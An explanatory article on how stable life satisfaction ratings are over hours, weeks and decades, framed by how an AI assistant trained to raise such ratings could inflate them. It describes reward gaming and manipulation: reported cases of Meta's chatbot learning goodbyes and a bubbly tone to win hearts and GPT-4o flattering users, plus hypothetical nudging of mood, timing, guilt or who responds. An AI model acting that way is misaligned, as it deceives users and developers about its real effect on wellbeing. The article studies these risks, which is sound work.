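# Temporal stability of life satisfaction reports and how far an AI assistant could inflate them

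## What is a life satisfaction report, and why might an AI assistant learn to inflate it?

A life satisfaction report is a person's rating of their life as a whole, given in answer to a single question or a short set of statements. Psychologists, economists and statistical offices use these ratings to learn how people think their lives are going. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023, close to 90% of the organisation's mostly high-income member countries collected them in national household surveys.

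The same person tends to give similar but not identical life satisfaction ratings from one year to the next. Some of the difference comes from the occasion, such as the person's mood that day or the questions that came just before. This matters beyond survey methodology once a company trains an AI assistant to raise the ratings, because the assistant could do so by helping people live better or by influencing their mood and thoughts around the time they answer.

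### One question or five statements

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends that statistical offices ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". Other large surveys use close variants, such as the one beginning "All things considered" in Lucas's 2018 review, *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*.

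The best-known longer instrument is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener, Emmons, Larsen and Griffin published in 1985. Respondents rate their agreement with each of five statements from 1 to 7. A University of Connecticut copy of the *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024) opens with "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and includes "I am satisfied with my life". The other three statements cover the conditions of the person's life, whether they have got the important things they want, and whether they would change much if they could live it over. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the five answers add up to a total between 5 and 35, where 20 is neutral and 31 or above is extremely satisfied. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, the scale gives respondents no time frame. The OECD question has a loose one,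 "these days".

Neither instrument is meant to measure mood. The OECD tells interviewers that its question seeks a considered judgment of life, not the respondent's current emotional state. It has separate mood questions about how happy, worried, calm or sad the person felt yesterday, and recommends them only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, since any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. A rating of a conversation is different from both mood and life satisfaction, and someone in the middle of a bad year can still enjoy a chat and press the thumbs-up button.

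Survey designers do not assume that respondents keep these judgments apart. The OECD advises placing wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, after neutral items such as age, and never straight after questions on income, discrimination or crime, because earlier questions can affect how people respond. An assistant that talks with someone every day could influence their answers in the same way if a conversation came shortly before the survey.

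Nobody can check a life satisfaction rating against an outside standard, the way they can check someone's reported height with a tape measure. Lucas makes this point and then reviews the indirect evidence that the ratings are valid, which is fairly good. People's ratings agree moderately with what friends and relatives say about them, they correlate with income, and low ratings predict suicidal behaviour. So the ratings do carry information about people's lives, which is why somebody might want an AI system to raise them.

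### What training on a reward does

Developers build a chatbot by training a model on a large amount of text and then adjusting its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, developers give the model a prompt, have it write several responses, and score each one. They then update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and training pushes the model to increase it.

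Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they scored well because they solved the user's problem or because they flattered the user. An exploit is a way of raising the reward without achieving what the developers meant the reward to measure. A model can learn one without any intention to deceive, as long as it sometimes produces the behaviour and receives a higher reward when it does.

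Suppose a company asked its users the OECD question every month and used the answer as the assistant's reward. Helping a user find a better job might raise the rating months later, but the effect would be mixed in with the effects of everything else that happened in between. A warm conversation about what is going well, just before the question appears, might raise it the same afternoon. So might asking on a Saturday, or making the user feel that a low answer would be a little unkind. If the assistant can affect who gets the question or who replies, the average can go up without anyone changing their answer.

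There is some evidence that a distant outcome gives training little signal. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, from voicing agreement in the next message to coming back days later, and used its predictions to choose between candidate replies. Predicted return alone barely distinguished the replies. The chosen reply had a median advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a weighted mix that included more immediate signals such as appreciation and insight.

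Suppose an AI assistant is trained using life satisfaction ratings as a reward. If users give the ratings weeks after their last conversation, the assistant may learn hardly any way to raise them, whether by improving users' lives or by inflating the ratings. If users give them at the end of a conversation, the assistant can learn to inflate the ratings much more easily than it can learn to improve users' lives.

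### What developers have trained on so far

The clearest worked example comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Because only about 0.1% of messages get one, the team trained a second model, on a million examples, to predict the probability that a response would earn a heart. They used that prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

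The version with the larger weight also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model answered several unclear messages in a row with another goodbye each time. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

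The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% gain. If such messages earn hearts at twice the usual rate, an extra two in every hundred would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful, "bubbly" tone that Han and colleagues also noticed. The heart count doesn't show whether that tone did users any good. The team chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the product in their second week, but they found that link among users of a chatbot that had not yet been trained to collect hearts.

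In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. The company thinks several changes contributed and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery. Small-scale tests before launch had looked fine because the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI later wrote that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

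Developers of recommender systems, the programs that choose what a video app shows next, have gone further towards asking people directly whether they are satisfied. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a working recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou partly on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" The app shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those prompts, so it collects less than one answer per ten thousand views. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed the same scarcity by training a model to predict the missing answers and basing the reward on its predictions, a method they tested in live experiments on a large platform.

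These surveys have an advantage that a life satisfaction survey would lack. Viewers rate a video at nearly the same time as they watch it, so pleasing them in the moment is close to showing them a good video. It is much further from improving their life as a whole, which is what a life satisfaction survey is meant to measure.

Ash comes closest to an outcome that matters in people's lives. Zhu and colleagues wanted to use change in depression symptoms, which clinicians track with a nine-item questionnaire called the PHQ-9, but could not measure it at their scale because the survey is a burden and too many people drop out. Instead, they combined return visits with signs of therapeutic progress. They chose return visits partly because heavier users of Ash tend to improve more on the PHQ-9.

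One of Zhu and colleagues' results, from conversations with simulated users, looks a lot like an inflated rating. When they chose replies purely for signals of warmth towards the chatbot, predicted return visits went up and signs of distress went down, but the simulated users also wrote shorter messages. They concluded that these users were disclosing less, and that the drop in distress did not show better welfare. Using a mix of 26 signals avoided the problem, and the version they trained on this mix improved retention among real users.

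### The proposal to train on long-term wellbeing

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that current training serves people badly when they ask an assistant about relationships or hard decisions, because what they want to hear often differs from what would help them. The paper calls for providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate the assistant and later, "where validated", to train it.

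The paper names the Satisfaction With Life Scale, but only for evaluation in studies. For training, it suggests signals that are easier to collect, such as whether a reply prompts the user to see another person's side, and some that are harder to collect, such as comparisons of whole conversations by how much regret followed. Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that follow-up data would be noisy and intrusive by arguing that the alternative is to keep optimising for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits.

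That is a fair reply to someone who prefers the status quo, but most of the difficulty lies in what counts as "validated". Meta's hearts would have passed a reasonable validation test before training began. A life satisfaction report could likewise track wellbeing well among people whom nobody is trying to influence, but less well once an assistant has had many chances to learn what changes people's answers.

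Nobody seems to have trained a system using life satisfaction itself as the reward. A search of preprints and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no published example, though it did not cover health apps that use mood ratings as a reward. Predictions about the effects of such a reward therefore have to rely on what psychologists know about life satisfaction ratings, which is mostly statistical.

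### Spread, correlation and the average

Five people rate their lives in one year and again in the next. The table gives two versions of the second year.

| | First year | Second year, neighbours swap | Second year, everyone gains a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Carla | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Ela | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Correlation with first year | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

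Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. In the first year, the five people's ratings are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points from the average of 7. The squares of those distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and their average, 2, is the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.4, and is in the same units as the ratings.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers go together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. To calculate it, researchers multiply each person's distance from the average in the first year by their distance in the second, keeping the plus and minus signs. They then average these products and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. When Ana and Ben trade places, and Dev and Ela do too, the products average 1.6 and the correlation is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. Researchers call this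 a retest correlation because it compares the same people at two times.

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If the last column came from five similar people who had used an assistant, and the first from five who had not, the averages would differ by 1 point and d would be 1 / 1.4, or about 0.7. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

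In the last column, everybody's rating went up by a point, which is a substantial effect, yet the retest correlation is a perfect 1.0. A retest correlation measures rank-order stability, or how far people keep their positions relative to one another, and a change that everyone shares doesn't affect those positions. National averages do change. Average life satisfaction in Britain was 7.7 in early 2019, 7.3 in early 2021, during the pandemic, and 7.5 in early 2026, according to *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), a bulletin from the ONS, the UK's statistical office. So when psychologists report that life satisfaction is stable, they are usually describing rank order, and this finding does not by itself rule out an assistant that nudges everybody's ratings upwards.

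Stability is still relevant because it helps show why ratings vary. Statistical models can divide the variance into a part that lasts for years, a part specific to the occasion, and error. Some of this is exploitable variance, which an assistant could influence through the immediate context without improving the person's life. How much could an assistant inflate a rating by influencing its momentary part? And would the inflation last until the next time the person was asked, or would it fade?

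## How do researchers separate the lasting part of a rating from the momentary part?

Researchers estimate how much of a life satisfaction rating is lasting and how much is momentary by having many people rate their lives several times. A single rating of 8 out of 10 isn't enough to separate the two, because part of it may come from something as brief as a pleasant lunch. If people's ratings still correlate after ten years, some of the differences between people are lasting. If the ratings correlate more strongly after one year than after ten, some of the differences fade over time.

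### Four parts of a rating

Suppose Mira answers the 0–10 question in a year when the average is 7. Her rating is that average plus four departures from it:

rating = average + lasting part + slowly changing part + occasion part + error

Suppose the average life satisfaction rating is 7 and Mira gives an 8. She has always been more contented than most people, which adds 1.2 points, while a divorce two years ago still takes off 0.8. An old friend rang this morning, so she would answer any question about her life slightly more positively today, and that adds 0.5. The last 0.1 is error, because she hesitated between two numbers and happened to pick the higher one.

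Researchers can estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between people, although nobody can observe the parts for Mira herself. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. In the invented example below, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance is 4.

| Component | Share of variance | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
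|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| Slowly changing | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Occasion | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Measurement error | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Whole rating | 1.00 | 4.0 | 2.00 |

The first two shares are not far from those that Lucas and Donnellan (2007), in *How stable is happiness*, estimated from two national surveys.

Researchers who treat the lasting and momentary parts of a rating as uncorrelated assume that people with a high lasting level are no more likely than others to be having a good year. This could be wrong if, for instance, contented people find better jobs and so keep having better years. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, identifies this assumption as the distinctive feature of a closely related model and notes that economists often use a different type of model for such data.

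### From the parts to a retest correlation

The slowly changing part needs one more number, the yearly carry-over, written φ (phi). It is the fraction of this year's departure that remains, on average, a year later:

slowly changing part this year = φ × slowly changing part last year + effect of new events

With φ = 0.9, Mira's −0.8 shrinks to −0.72 next year and about −0.65 the year after, unless something new happens to her. Half of it is gone after six and a half years. Across the population, new events add as much variance as fades, so the spread stays the same.

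A retest correlation starts from the product of each person's two distances from the average. Each distance now has four parts, so multiplying the first rating by the second gives sixteen products. Twelve of them pair different parts, such as the lasting part with error, and average zero because the parts are uncorrelated. That leaves four:

- The lasting part is the same both times, so its product averages its variance, 1.6.
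- After k years, a fraction φ^k of the slowly changing part remains, so its product averages 1.2 × φ^k. New events add nothing, because they are unrelated to where the person started.
- The occasion parts belong to two unrelated days, and their product averages zero.
- The two errors are also unrelated, and their product averages zero.

Dividing by the total variance of 4 turns the variances into shares. If T is the lasting share and S the slowly changing share, then

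retest correlation after k years = T + S·φ^k

Usami (2026), in *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model*, derives the same result in terms of variances.

In the example, the correlation after one year is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.67. It falls to 0.58 after five years and 0.50 after ten, and eventually levels off at 0.40.

If an interviewer asks the question twice within an hour, the slowly changing part has no time to change. If the person's mood and surroundings also stay the same, the two ratings share the occasion part too, and the correlation is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80, which is below 1 only because of error. If something in the interview completely changed the occasion part, the correlation would be 0.70.

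The correlation between two ratings is 0.13 lower when they are made a year apart than when they are made an hour apart. Only 0.03 of that drop comes from slow change in how people's lives are going. The other 0.10 occurs because ratings a year apart are made on different occasions.

### Working backwards with the STARTS model

Researchers' standard tool for estimating the shares from the correlations is the STARTS model, which David Kenny and Alex Zautra developed in the 1990s. The name stands for stable trait, autoregressive trait and state. The stable trait is the lasting component. The autoregressive trait changes slowly, and "autoregressive" means that each value depends partly on the one before it. The state is whatever belongs to a single round of the survey.

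The model can recover the shares from a survey that questions the same people in four successive years. Such a survey provides correlations for gaps of one, two and three years, which in the example are 0.6700, 0.6430 and 0.6187. All three include the same lasting share, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts each correlation from the one before it. The first drop is 0.0270 and the second is 0.0243.

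The second drop is 0.9 times the first, so φ is 0.9. The first drop equals S × φ × (1 − φ), or S × 0.09, so S is 0.30. Subtracting 0.30 × 0.9 from the one-year correlation of 0.67 leaves a lasting share of 0.40. The remaining 0.30 of the variance is the state.

The model has three unknowns and each gap supplies one equation, so it needs at least four rounds. Real data never fit these equations exactly, so researchers usually have software search for the values that make all the observed variances and correlations most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

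The word "state" can be confusing because its meaning varies between papers. In STARTS, it means what is left over in a single round. *Stability and Change of Well Being* (Schimmack, Krause and colleagues, 2010) and several other papers use it for the slowly changing component, so two papers can report very different "state" shares even when their findings agree.

### Telling the occasion from error

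The leftover 0.30 in the example consists of 0.10 for the occasion and 0.20 for error, but researchers can't work out that split from yearly correlations. If all 0.30 were error, or all of it were the occasion, the correlation would still be 0.67 after one year and 0.58 after five, because neither part carries over to the next year. Surveying more people or adding more years wouldn't separate them.

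Many studies count everything except the lasting part of a rating as error. This is a cautious way to estimate how reliable a survey question is, but it doesn't show how much of a rating an AI assistant could influence. It combines mood, which an assistant might be able to improve, with random slips between 7 and 8, which it can't control.

Ideally, researchers would ask the same person the same question many times at the same moment and see how much the answers vary. Eid (2018) points out in *Statistical Approaches to Analyzing Well-being Data* that this is impossible, so researchers need other designs. One is to ask several questions about the same thing in one sitting. If Mira's phone call has brightened her view of her life, it should raise her answers to all of them, whereas a slip in answering one question affects only that answer.

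With latent state-trait models, researchers treat what a person's answers have in common in each round as the person's true level at that time. "Latent" means inferred rather than observed. They then compare these levels across rounds to separate what persists from what belongs to the occasion. Eid describes a version that also lets departures carry over from one round to the next, as in STARTS. *Fitting single- and multiple-indicator STARTS models as dynamic structural equation models* (Nestler, Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2025) covers STARTS with either one question or several in each round.

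Suppose the survey in the example adds a second life satisfaction question with the same four shares. Answers to the two questions in one sitting differ only in error, so they correlate at 0.80. The lasting and slowly changing shares add up to 0.70, as the yearly correlations showed. The difference, 0.10, is the occasion component. The two questions would have correlated at 0.70 if the remaining 0.30 were all error, and at 1.00 if it were all occasion.

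#### When the questions differ

*The Predictive Validity of Item Effect Variables in the Satisfaction With Life* (Sengewald, Erhardt and Gnambs, 2023) analyzes three yearly rounds of answers from 2,543 people in the Netherlands to the five statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Its model divides an answer into the person's lasting level, the situation, random error and an effect of the particular statement on that person. Two questions rarely measure exactly the same thing, so someone may be content now and still disagree, year after year, that they would change almost nothing if they could live their life over.

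Researchers who ignore such differences underestimate the occasion component. Suppose 0.05 of the lasting share in the example is specific to each question. The two questions then correlate at 0.75 in the same sitting, and a researcher who subtracted 0.70 would get an occasion component of 0.05, half its true size. Researchers can avoid this error by also correlating different questions across years. Those correlations are 0.05 lower too, at 0.62 instead of 0.67 after one year, so the question-specific part cancels out in the subtraction.

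Researchers usually pick one statement as the reference and describe the others by how they differ from it. Sengewald and colleagues warn that the estimated variances can change substantially with that choice. Using "I am satisfied with my life" as the reference gives a measure of present satisfaction, while using the statement about living one's life over gives a more backward-looking measure.

#### Using ratings of health, income and housing

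National surveys often have only one question about life as a whole, but many also ask about satisfaction with particular areas of life. In *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, Lucas and Donnellan (2012) used these added ratings to separate variation specific to the occasion from measurement error in four national surveys with more than 68,000 people. Their estimates of reliability, the share of variance that is not error, averaged 16% higher than those from the single-question model. In a later review, Lucas gave reliability as about 0.67 for the earlier single-question estimate and closer to 0.75 with the added ratings. The single-question model had therefore counted some real variation specific to the occasion as error.

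The estimate depends on how well the added ratings stand in for a second question about life as a whole. Schimmack (2019) used the average of German respondents' satisfaction with their health, finances, recreation and housing, although an earlier analysis had found that recreation and housing hardly mattered to the overall rating. If a good mood lifts Mira's view of her life but not of her flat, its effect would still count partly as error. But if she gives every question a higher rating that day, the model counts the increase as part of the momentary component, even if she feels no different.

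The occasion component is therefore only a rough measure of an assistant's influence. It includes the effects of genuine good news unrelated to the assistant. It also misses any influence that affects only one question, such as a remark that changes how the user interprets "satisfied".

#### Asking again after a few weeks

Researchers can also split the remaining variation by asking the same question again much sooner than a year later. Schimmack, Krause and colleagues had 15 years of annual ratings from a German survey, and some respondents answered again after six weeks.

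In the invented example, about 99% of the slowly changing part remains after six weeks, so STARTS predicts a correlation of almost exactly 0.70. Any correlation above that must come from something that lasts for weeks but not for a year. Schimmack and colleagues found such a component. The leftover parts of the two life satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.23, which puts the component at roughly a tenth of the total variance, though the estimate is imprecise. They concluded that most of the leftover variance was random error.

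But interviews six weeks apart can't detect a mood that lasts an afternoon. Mira's phone call would affect several of her answers that day and be forgotten by the second interview, so its effect would count as part of the occasion in the first method and as error in the second. A conversation with an assistant just before a survey could easily have the same short-lived effect, so ratings collected in the same sitting are the better evidence of how much an assistant could influence a rating at the moment of answering.

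When researchers ask twice within an hour, more of the momentary circumstances stay the same. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes measurement error look smaller than it is.

### How the timing of the surveys affects the answer

Even the split between the lasting and slowly changing parts can be fragile. The table compares the example with a second set of invented shares, in which the lasting part is half as large and the slowly changing part fades more slowly.

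| Years between ratings | Lasting 0.40, slowly changing 0.30, φ = 0.90 | Lasting 0.20, slowly changing 0.50, φ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

A four-year survey covers only the first three rows, where the figures are identical to two decimal places. In a survey of 1,000 people, chance commonly shifts a correlation of this size by about 0.02, so even the ten-year figures are hard to tell apart. The difference becomes obvious only at a gap of about twenty years. Researchers who run short studies can therefore mistake something that wears off slowly for something that lasts.

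Usami (2026) tested how often the calculation fails by generating artificial data that followed the STARTS model exactly and then trying to recover the shares. With 200 people and four rounds, maximum likelihood gave at least one variance that was negative or practically zero in about two thirds of attempts. With 1,000 people and eight rounds, this happened in 11% or 22% of attempts, depending on how much error the data contained. These figures are for a carry-over of 0.3, much lower than the 0.9 in the example. The failure rates fell when he raised the carry-over to 0.5.

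Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior expectations about plausible values, avoided the impossible results. But those expectations also influenced the estimates, which tended to be more biased than maximum likelihood estimates.

More survey rounds would help, but Usami wrote in 2022 that studies using related models typically have two to six rounds and rarely have ten or more. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) worked around this by pooling retest correlations from many studies and fitting one model to them all. Pooling covers a wide range of gaps between tests without requiring any single survey to run for decades, but the studies also differ in their questions and respondents.

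The usual versions of these models also treat each person's lasting level as fixed. If some people's levels drift steadily up or down during a study, the estimated shares can be wrong, as *Distinguishing state variability from trait change* (2015) warns. A model that allows for individual trends can help, but only with enough rounds to distinguish a trend from a run of good years.

### What the lasting component contains

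The lasting component reflects differences between people that stayed the same during the study. Some of those differences may come from temperament, and others from circumstances that happened not to change, such as a secure income or a chronic illness. The lasting component is therefore not necessarily a natural level of happiness that can't change. A new treatment for the illness, for example, could raise the ratings of everyone who has it.

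The lasting part of a rating can also include habits of answering. Some people describe themselves favourably whatever the question (halo), and some tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence). Schimmack estimated both from people's answers to a personality questionnaire. After he removed random error, lasting differences made up about 55% of the variance in his measure of life satisfaction. Halo accounted for 2 to 4 of those percentage points, and acquiescence for no more than 1. Personality traits, mainly a tendency to worry, explained some of the rest, but 38 points remained unexplained. These two habits therefore seem to be a small part of what lasts, at least as far as a short personality questionnaire can detect them.

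Inflation could become part of the lasting component of a rating. Suppose an assistant leads a random half of the people in the example to answer one point higher every year, while their lives stay the same. Because the extra point recurs every year, the model counts it as a lasting difference between people. The lasting share rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the one-year retest correlation from 0.67 to 0.69, so the ratings look slightly more stable.

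## How stable are the reports over an hour, a week and a decade?

Much of the disagreement between two life satisfaction ratings is present within an hour, and changes in people's lives take many years to add as much again. When people answered a single question twice in the same interview, their ratings correlated at 0.62 in one study and 0.80 in another. Such ratings correlate at about 0.6 when taken a year apart. In a German survey that ran for 17 years, the lowest correlation between any two years was 0.24.

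### Twice in one interview

In 1999, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack wrote that when an interviewer asks a wellbeing question twice within an hour, the answers usually correlate at about 0.40 and never above 0.60. If so, people would hardly have a settled view of their lives. Schimmack and colleagues argue that their claim misrepresents the evidence. One meta-analysis of large surveys put the average short-term correlation at about 0.6, and another found correlations consistently above that figure even for single questions.

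In *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* (Lucas, Freedman and Cornman, 2018), participants rated their lives at the beginning and end of an interview lasting about an hour, and the two ratings correlated at 0.62. They had also rated their lives in several earlier years, which made the study an unusually good way to find out what happens between the two answers.

That figure could be low because people answer imprecisely both times, or because the questions in between gave them something new to think about. Ratings from earlier years help to tell these explanations apart. If the interview had made people think about matters unrelated to their usual view of their lives, the closing rating should correlate less with the earlier ratings than the opening one does. Lucas reports in his review that both correlated with the earlier ratings equally well, at roughly 0.40 to 0.50.

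A rough calculation shows how big a difference to expect. Suppose error alone would have lowered the correlation within the interview to 0.75, which is close to the higher of Lucas's two reliability figures for a single question. To lower it further to 0.62, new thoughts would have to add about 46% to the variance of the closing rating. If the opening rating correlated with earlier years at 0.45, the closing rating would then correlate with them at only about 0.37.

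This comparison can miss a change in a person's state during the interview. Suppose Mira starts cheerful after her friend's phone call and ends tired. One passing influence has replaced another of about the same size, so both ratings predict her earlier years equally well. Lucas, Freedman and Cornman also checked directly whether the interview's content affected the final rating and found only small effects. They did not rule out tiredness or boredom, but most of the disagreement is probably error.

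The 0.80 figure comes from a survey in Victoria, Australia, which followed 502 adults from 1981 to 1989. *Correlational findings*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists it as the correlation between answers at the beginning and end of the interview. Respondents chose among nine labelled answers, from "terrible" to "delighted", and may have found a word easier to repeat than a number. They may also have remembered their first answer.

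### From two weeks to a year

In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) asked 229 women about their life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.59, hardly lower than in the one-hour study.

In the German survey with a six-week retest, the two ratings correlated at 0.71 among regular panel members, who had answered the same question every year, but at only 0.55 among people new to the survey. People seem to answer more consistently once they are used to the question, which Schimmack and colleagues call a practice effect. Ehrhardt, Saris and Veenhoven (2000), in *Stability of life-satisfaction*, had already estimated that the error in German ratings shrinks by 10% over ten years, largely because respondents learn.

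An assistant that asked its users for a rating every month would soon have practised respondents too. Their ratings would contain less error, which would make it easier for training to pick up both real improvements in their lives and inflated ratings.

The same panel members' ratings correlated at 0.62 when taken a year apart, or at 0.57 when the later rating came from the retest. These correlations are 0.09 to 0.14 lower than after six weeks. Slow change can explain only about 0.03 of the drop, since Schimmack and colleagues estimate that 89% of the slowly changing part of a rating carries over from one year to the next. The rest probably comes mostly from influences that last for weeks but not for a year.

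Scales with several questions give higher correlations, because errors in separate answers partly cancel out. The table compares single questions with the five-statement Satisfaction With Life Scale. The figures for the scale come from *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025), which reports a six-year test and earlier results for shorter gaps.

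| Time between ratings | One question | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.62, 0.80 | |
| Two weeks | 0.59 | 0.74, 0.82 |
| Four to ten weeks | 0.55, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| One year | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Six years | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.66 |

The six-year row shows the effect of asking more questions most clearly, because both figures come from the same people on the same two occasions. The individual statements correlated at 0.52 to 0.56, while the five-statement totals correlated at 0.66. The one-hour figure of 0.62 comes from a single question, so the higher six-year figure for the totals doesn't show that people's answers are more consistent after six years than after an hour.

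Eid and Diener (2004) measured life satisfaction repeatedly over four weeks. *Life Satisfaction Set Point* (Fujita and Diener, 2005) reports that in their data, stable differences between people accounted for 74% of the variance, the occasion for 16% and random error for the rest. Fujita and Diener describe the 74% as a share of the "reliable variance", but it must be a share of the total, because the three shares add up to 100% only if error is included. The stable share is large because it includes differences that change too slowly to fade within four weeks.

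Schimmack and colleagues cite a different figure from the same study, writing that biases that push several answers in the same direction accounted for 10% of the variance. A researcher would want to remove such biases from the occasion component, since they do not reflect a change in how people see their lives. But an assistant trained on the ratings would be rewarded as much for causing a bias that raises all the answers as for improving people's lives.

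### Over years and decades

Lucas and Donnellan (2007) analysed yearly life satisfaction ratings from national panels in Germany and Britain. They estimated that 34–38% of the variance was lasting and 29–34% was slowly changing, which leaves about a third for the effects of the occasion and error combined.

In their later study of four panels, Lucas and Donnellan used ratings of particular areas of life to separate the effect of the occasion from error. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much of that third comes from each. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*, a ten-year study of personality that cites these results, gives an average reliability of 0.72. That was 16% higher than the simpler model's estimate, which must therefore have been about 0.62. The difference, about a tenth of the total variance, is the occasion component. In the six-week retest in Germany,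 short-lived but real variation was also estimated at about a tenth.

Ehrhardt and colleagues arrived at a higher figure. They attributed 23% of the initial variance to error in responding and another 19% to error in estimating one's own satisfaction. Schimmack and colleagues interpret the 19% as variation specific to the occasion, but they doubt the split because it relies on an estimate of error from other samples. They also think 23% is too low, because repeated questions within an hour suggest 30–40%.

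In the German panel, Schimmack and colleagues found that about half of the reliable variance in ratings (the part that carries over) is lasting and half slowly changes. In their meta-analysis, Anusic and Schimmack found that changing influences made up 42–56% of the reliable variance in life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, compared with 17% in personality traits. If a single question has a reliability of about 0.67, lasting influences account for 29–39% of the total variance. Stability also increased with age.

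#### A test over six years

Hinz and colleagues' study provides new data for checking these estimates. In it, 4,999 people from a random sample of residents of Leipzig, Germany, completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale twice, about six years apart. Lucas and Donnellan's shares, together with the German carry-over of 0.89, predict that answers to a single question should correlate at about 0.52 over six years. The correlations for the scale's five statements ranged from 0.52 to 0.56.

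The average total was 27.0 out of 35 both times. But the changes in individual totals had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so probably about a third of people moved up or down by more than that. Some of this movement was probably real, since people whose anxiety fell tended to become more satisfied, with a correlation of −0.30 between the two changes.

The overall correlation was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.54 among men under 40 to 0.72 among men in their forties. It may also be slightly too high, because nearly half of the people who completed the scale the first time did not do so again. They had been less satisfied on average than those who did, by an effect size of 0.20, and Fujita and Diener found that less satisfied people's ratings vary more from year to year.

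Averages are not always as steady as the one in Leipzig. Lau and Tov (2024), in *Stability and Changeability of Life Satisfaction across Time Frames and Time Points*, report that a shock to the whole population moved the average, while people largely kept their rank order.

#### The trouble with longer gaps

The same calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.41 after sixteen years. Fujita and Diener had data that could test this, from 3,608 Germans who rated their life as a whole every year from 1984 to 2000. The correlations between pairs of years fell as the gap widened, from a high of 0.63 to a low of 0.24.

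A lasting share of 34–38% should prevent this, because it sets a minimum for the correlation. Practice effects can explain only part of the shortfall. If first-year ratings were as unreliable as those of newcomers in the six-week retest, the predicted correlation would drop from 0.41 to about 0.37. It seems more likely that some of what looks permanent in a survey of about ten years is change that takes decades.

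Other evidence also suggests a lower floor. Schimmack and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which retest correlations levelled off at about 0.20 and 0.25, and Ehrhardt and colleagues put the stable share at 29%. The Australian survey is an exception, since it found a correlation of 0.47 after both four and eight years, but that survey was much smaller. The lasting share of a single rating is therefore probably between a fifth and two fifths, and longer studies tend to give lower estimates.

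Fujita and Diener also compared each person's average for the first five years with their average for the last five. Averaging removes most of the effect of any one day, so a good mood in one interview can't explain a change. The two averages correlated at 0.51. About 24% of people changed by a statistically significant amount, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and three times as many of them fell as rose. Nearly 9% of people moved by 3 points or more on the 0–10 scale. Life satisfaction was about as stable as household income and less stable than body weight, blood pressure or personality.

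#### Stable ratings can still reflect mood

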